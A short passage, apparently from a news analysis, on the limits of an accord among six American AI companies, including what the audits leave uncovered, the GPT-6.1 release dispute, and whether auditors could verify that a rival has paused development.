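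These steps could make carelessness harder to hide, but they don't limit how much compute a company buys or how quickly it trains a stronger model. Each company also still decides what is safe enough to release, which Jackson objected to in the case of GPT-6.1. All six companies are American, so the accord gives them no assurance about China, the rival the White House worries about most.

Auditors could still help with the problem that developers say prevents them from slowing down. A company can't see its rivals' unreleased models, but an auditor working inside a rival could confirm that the rival had held a model back. That would reassure competitors only if the auditor could publish the finding and the competitors trusted it. Even then, a company that learned its rival had paused might use the pause to get ahead.
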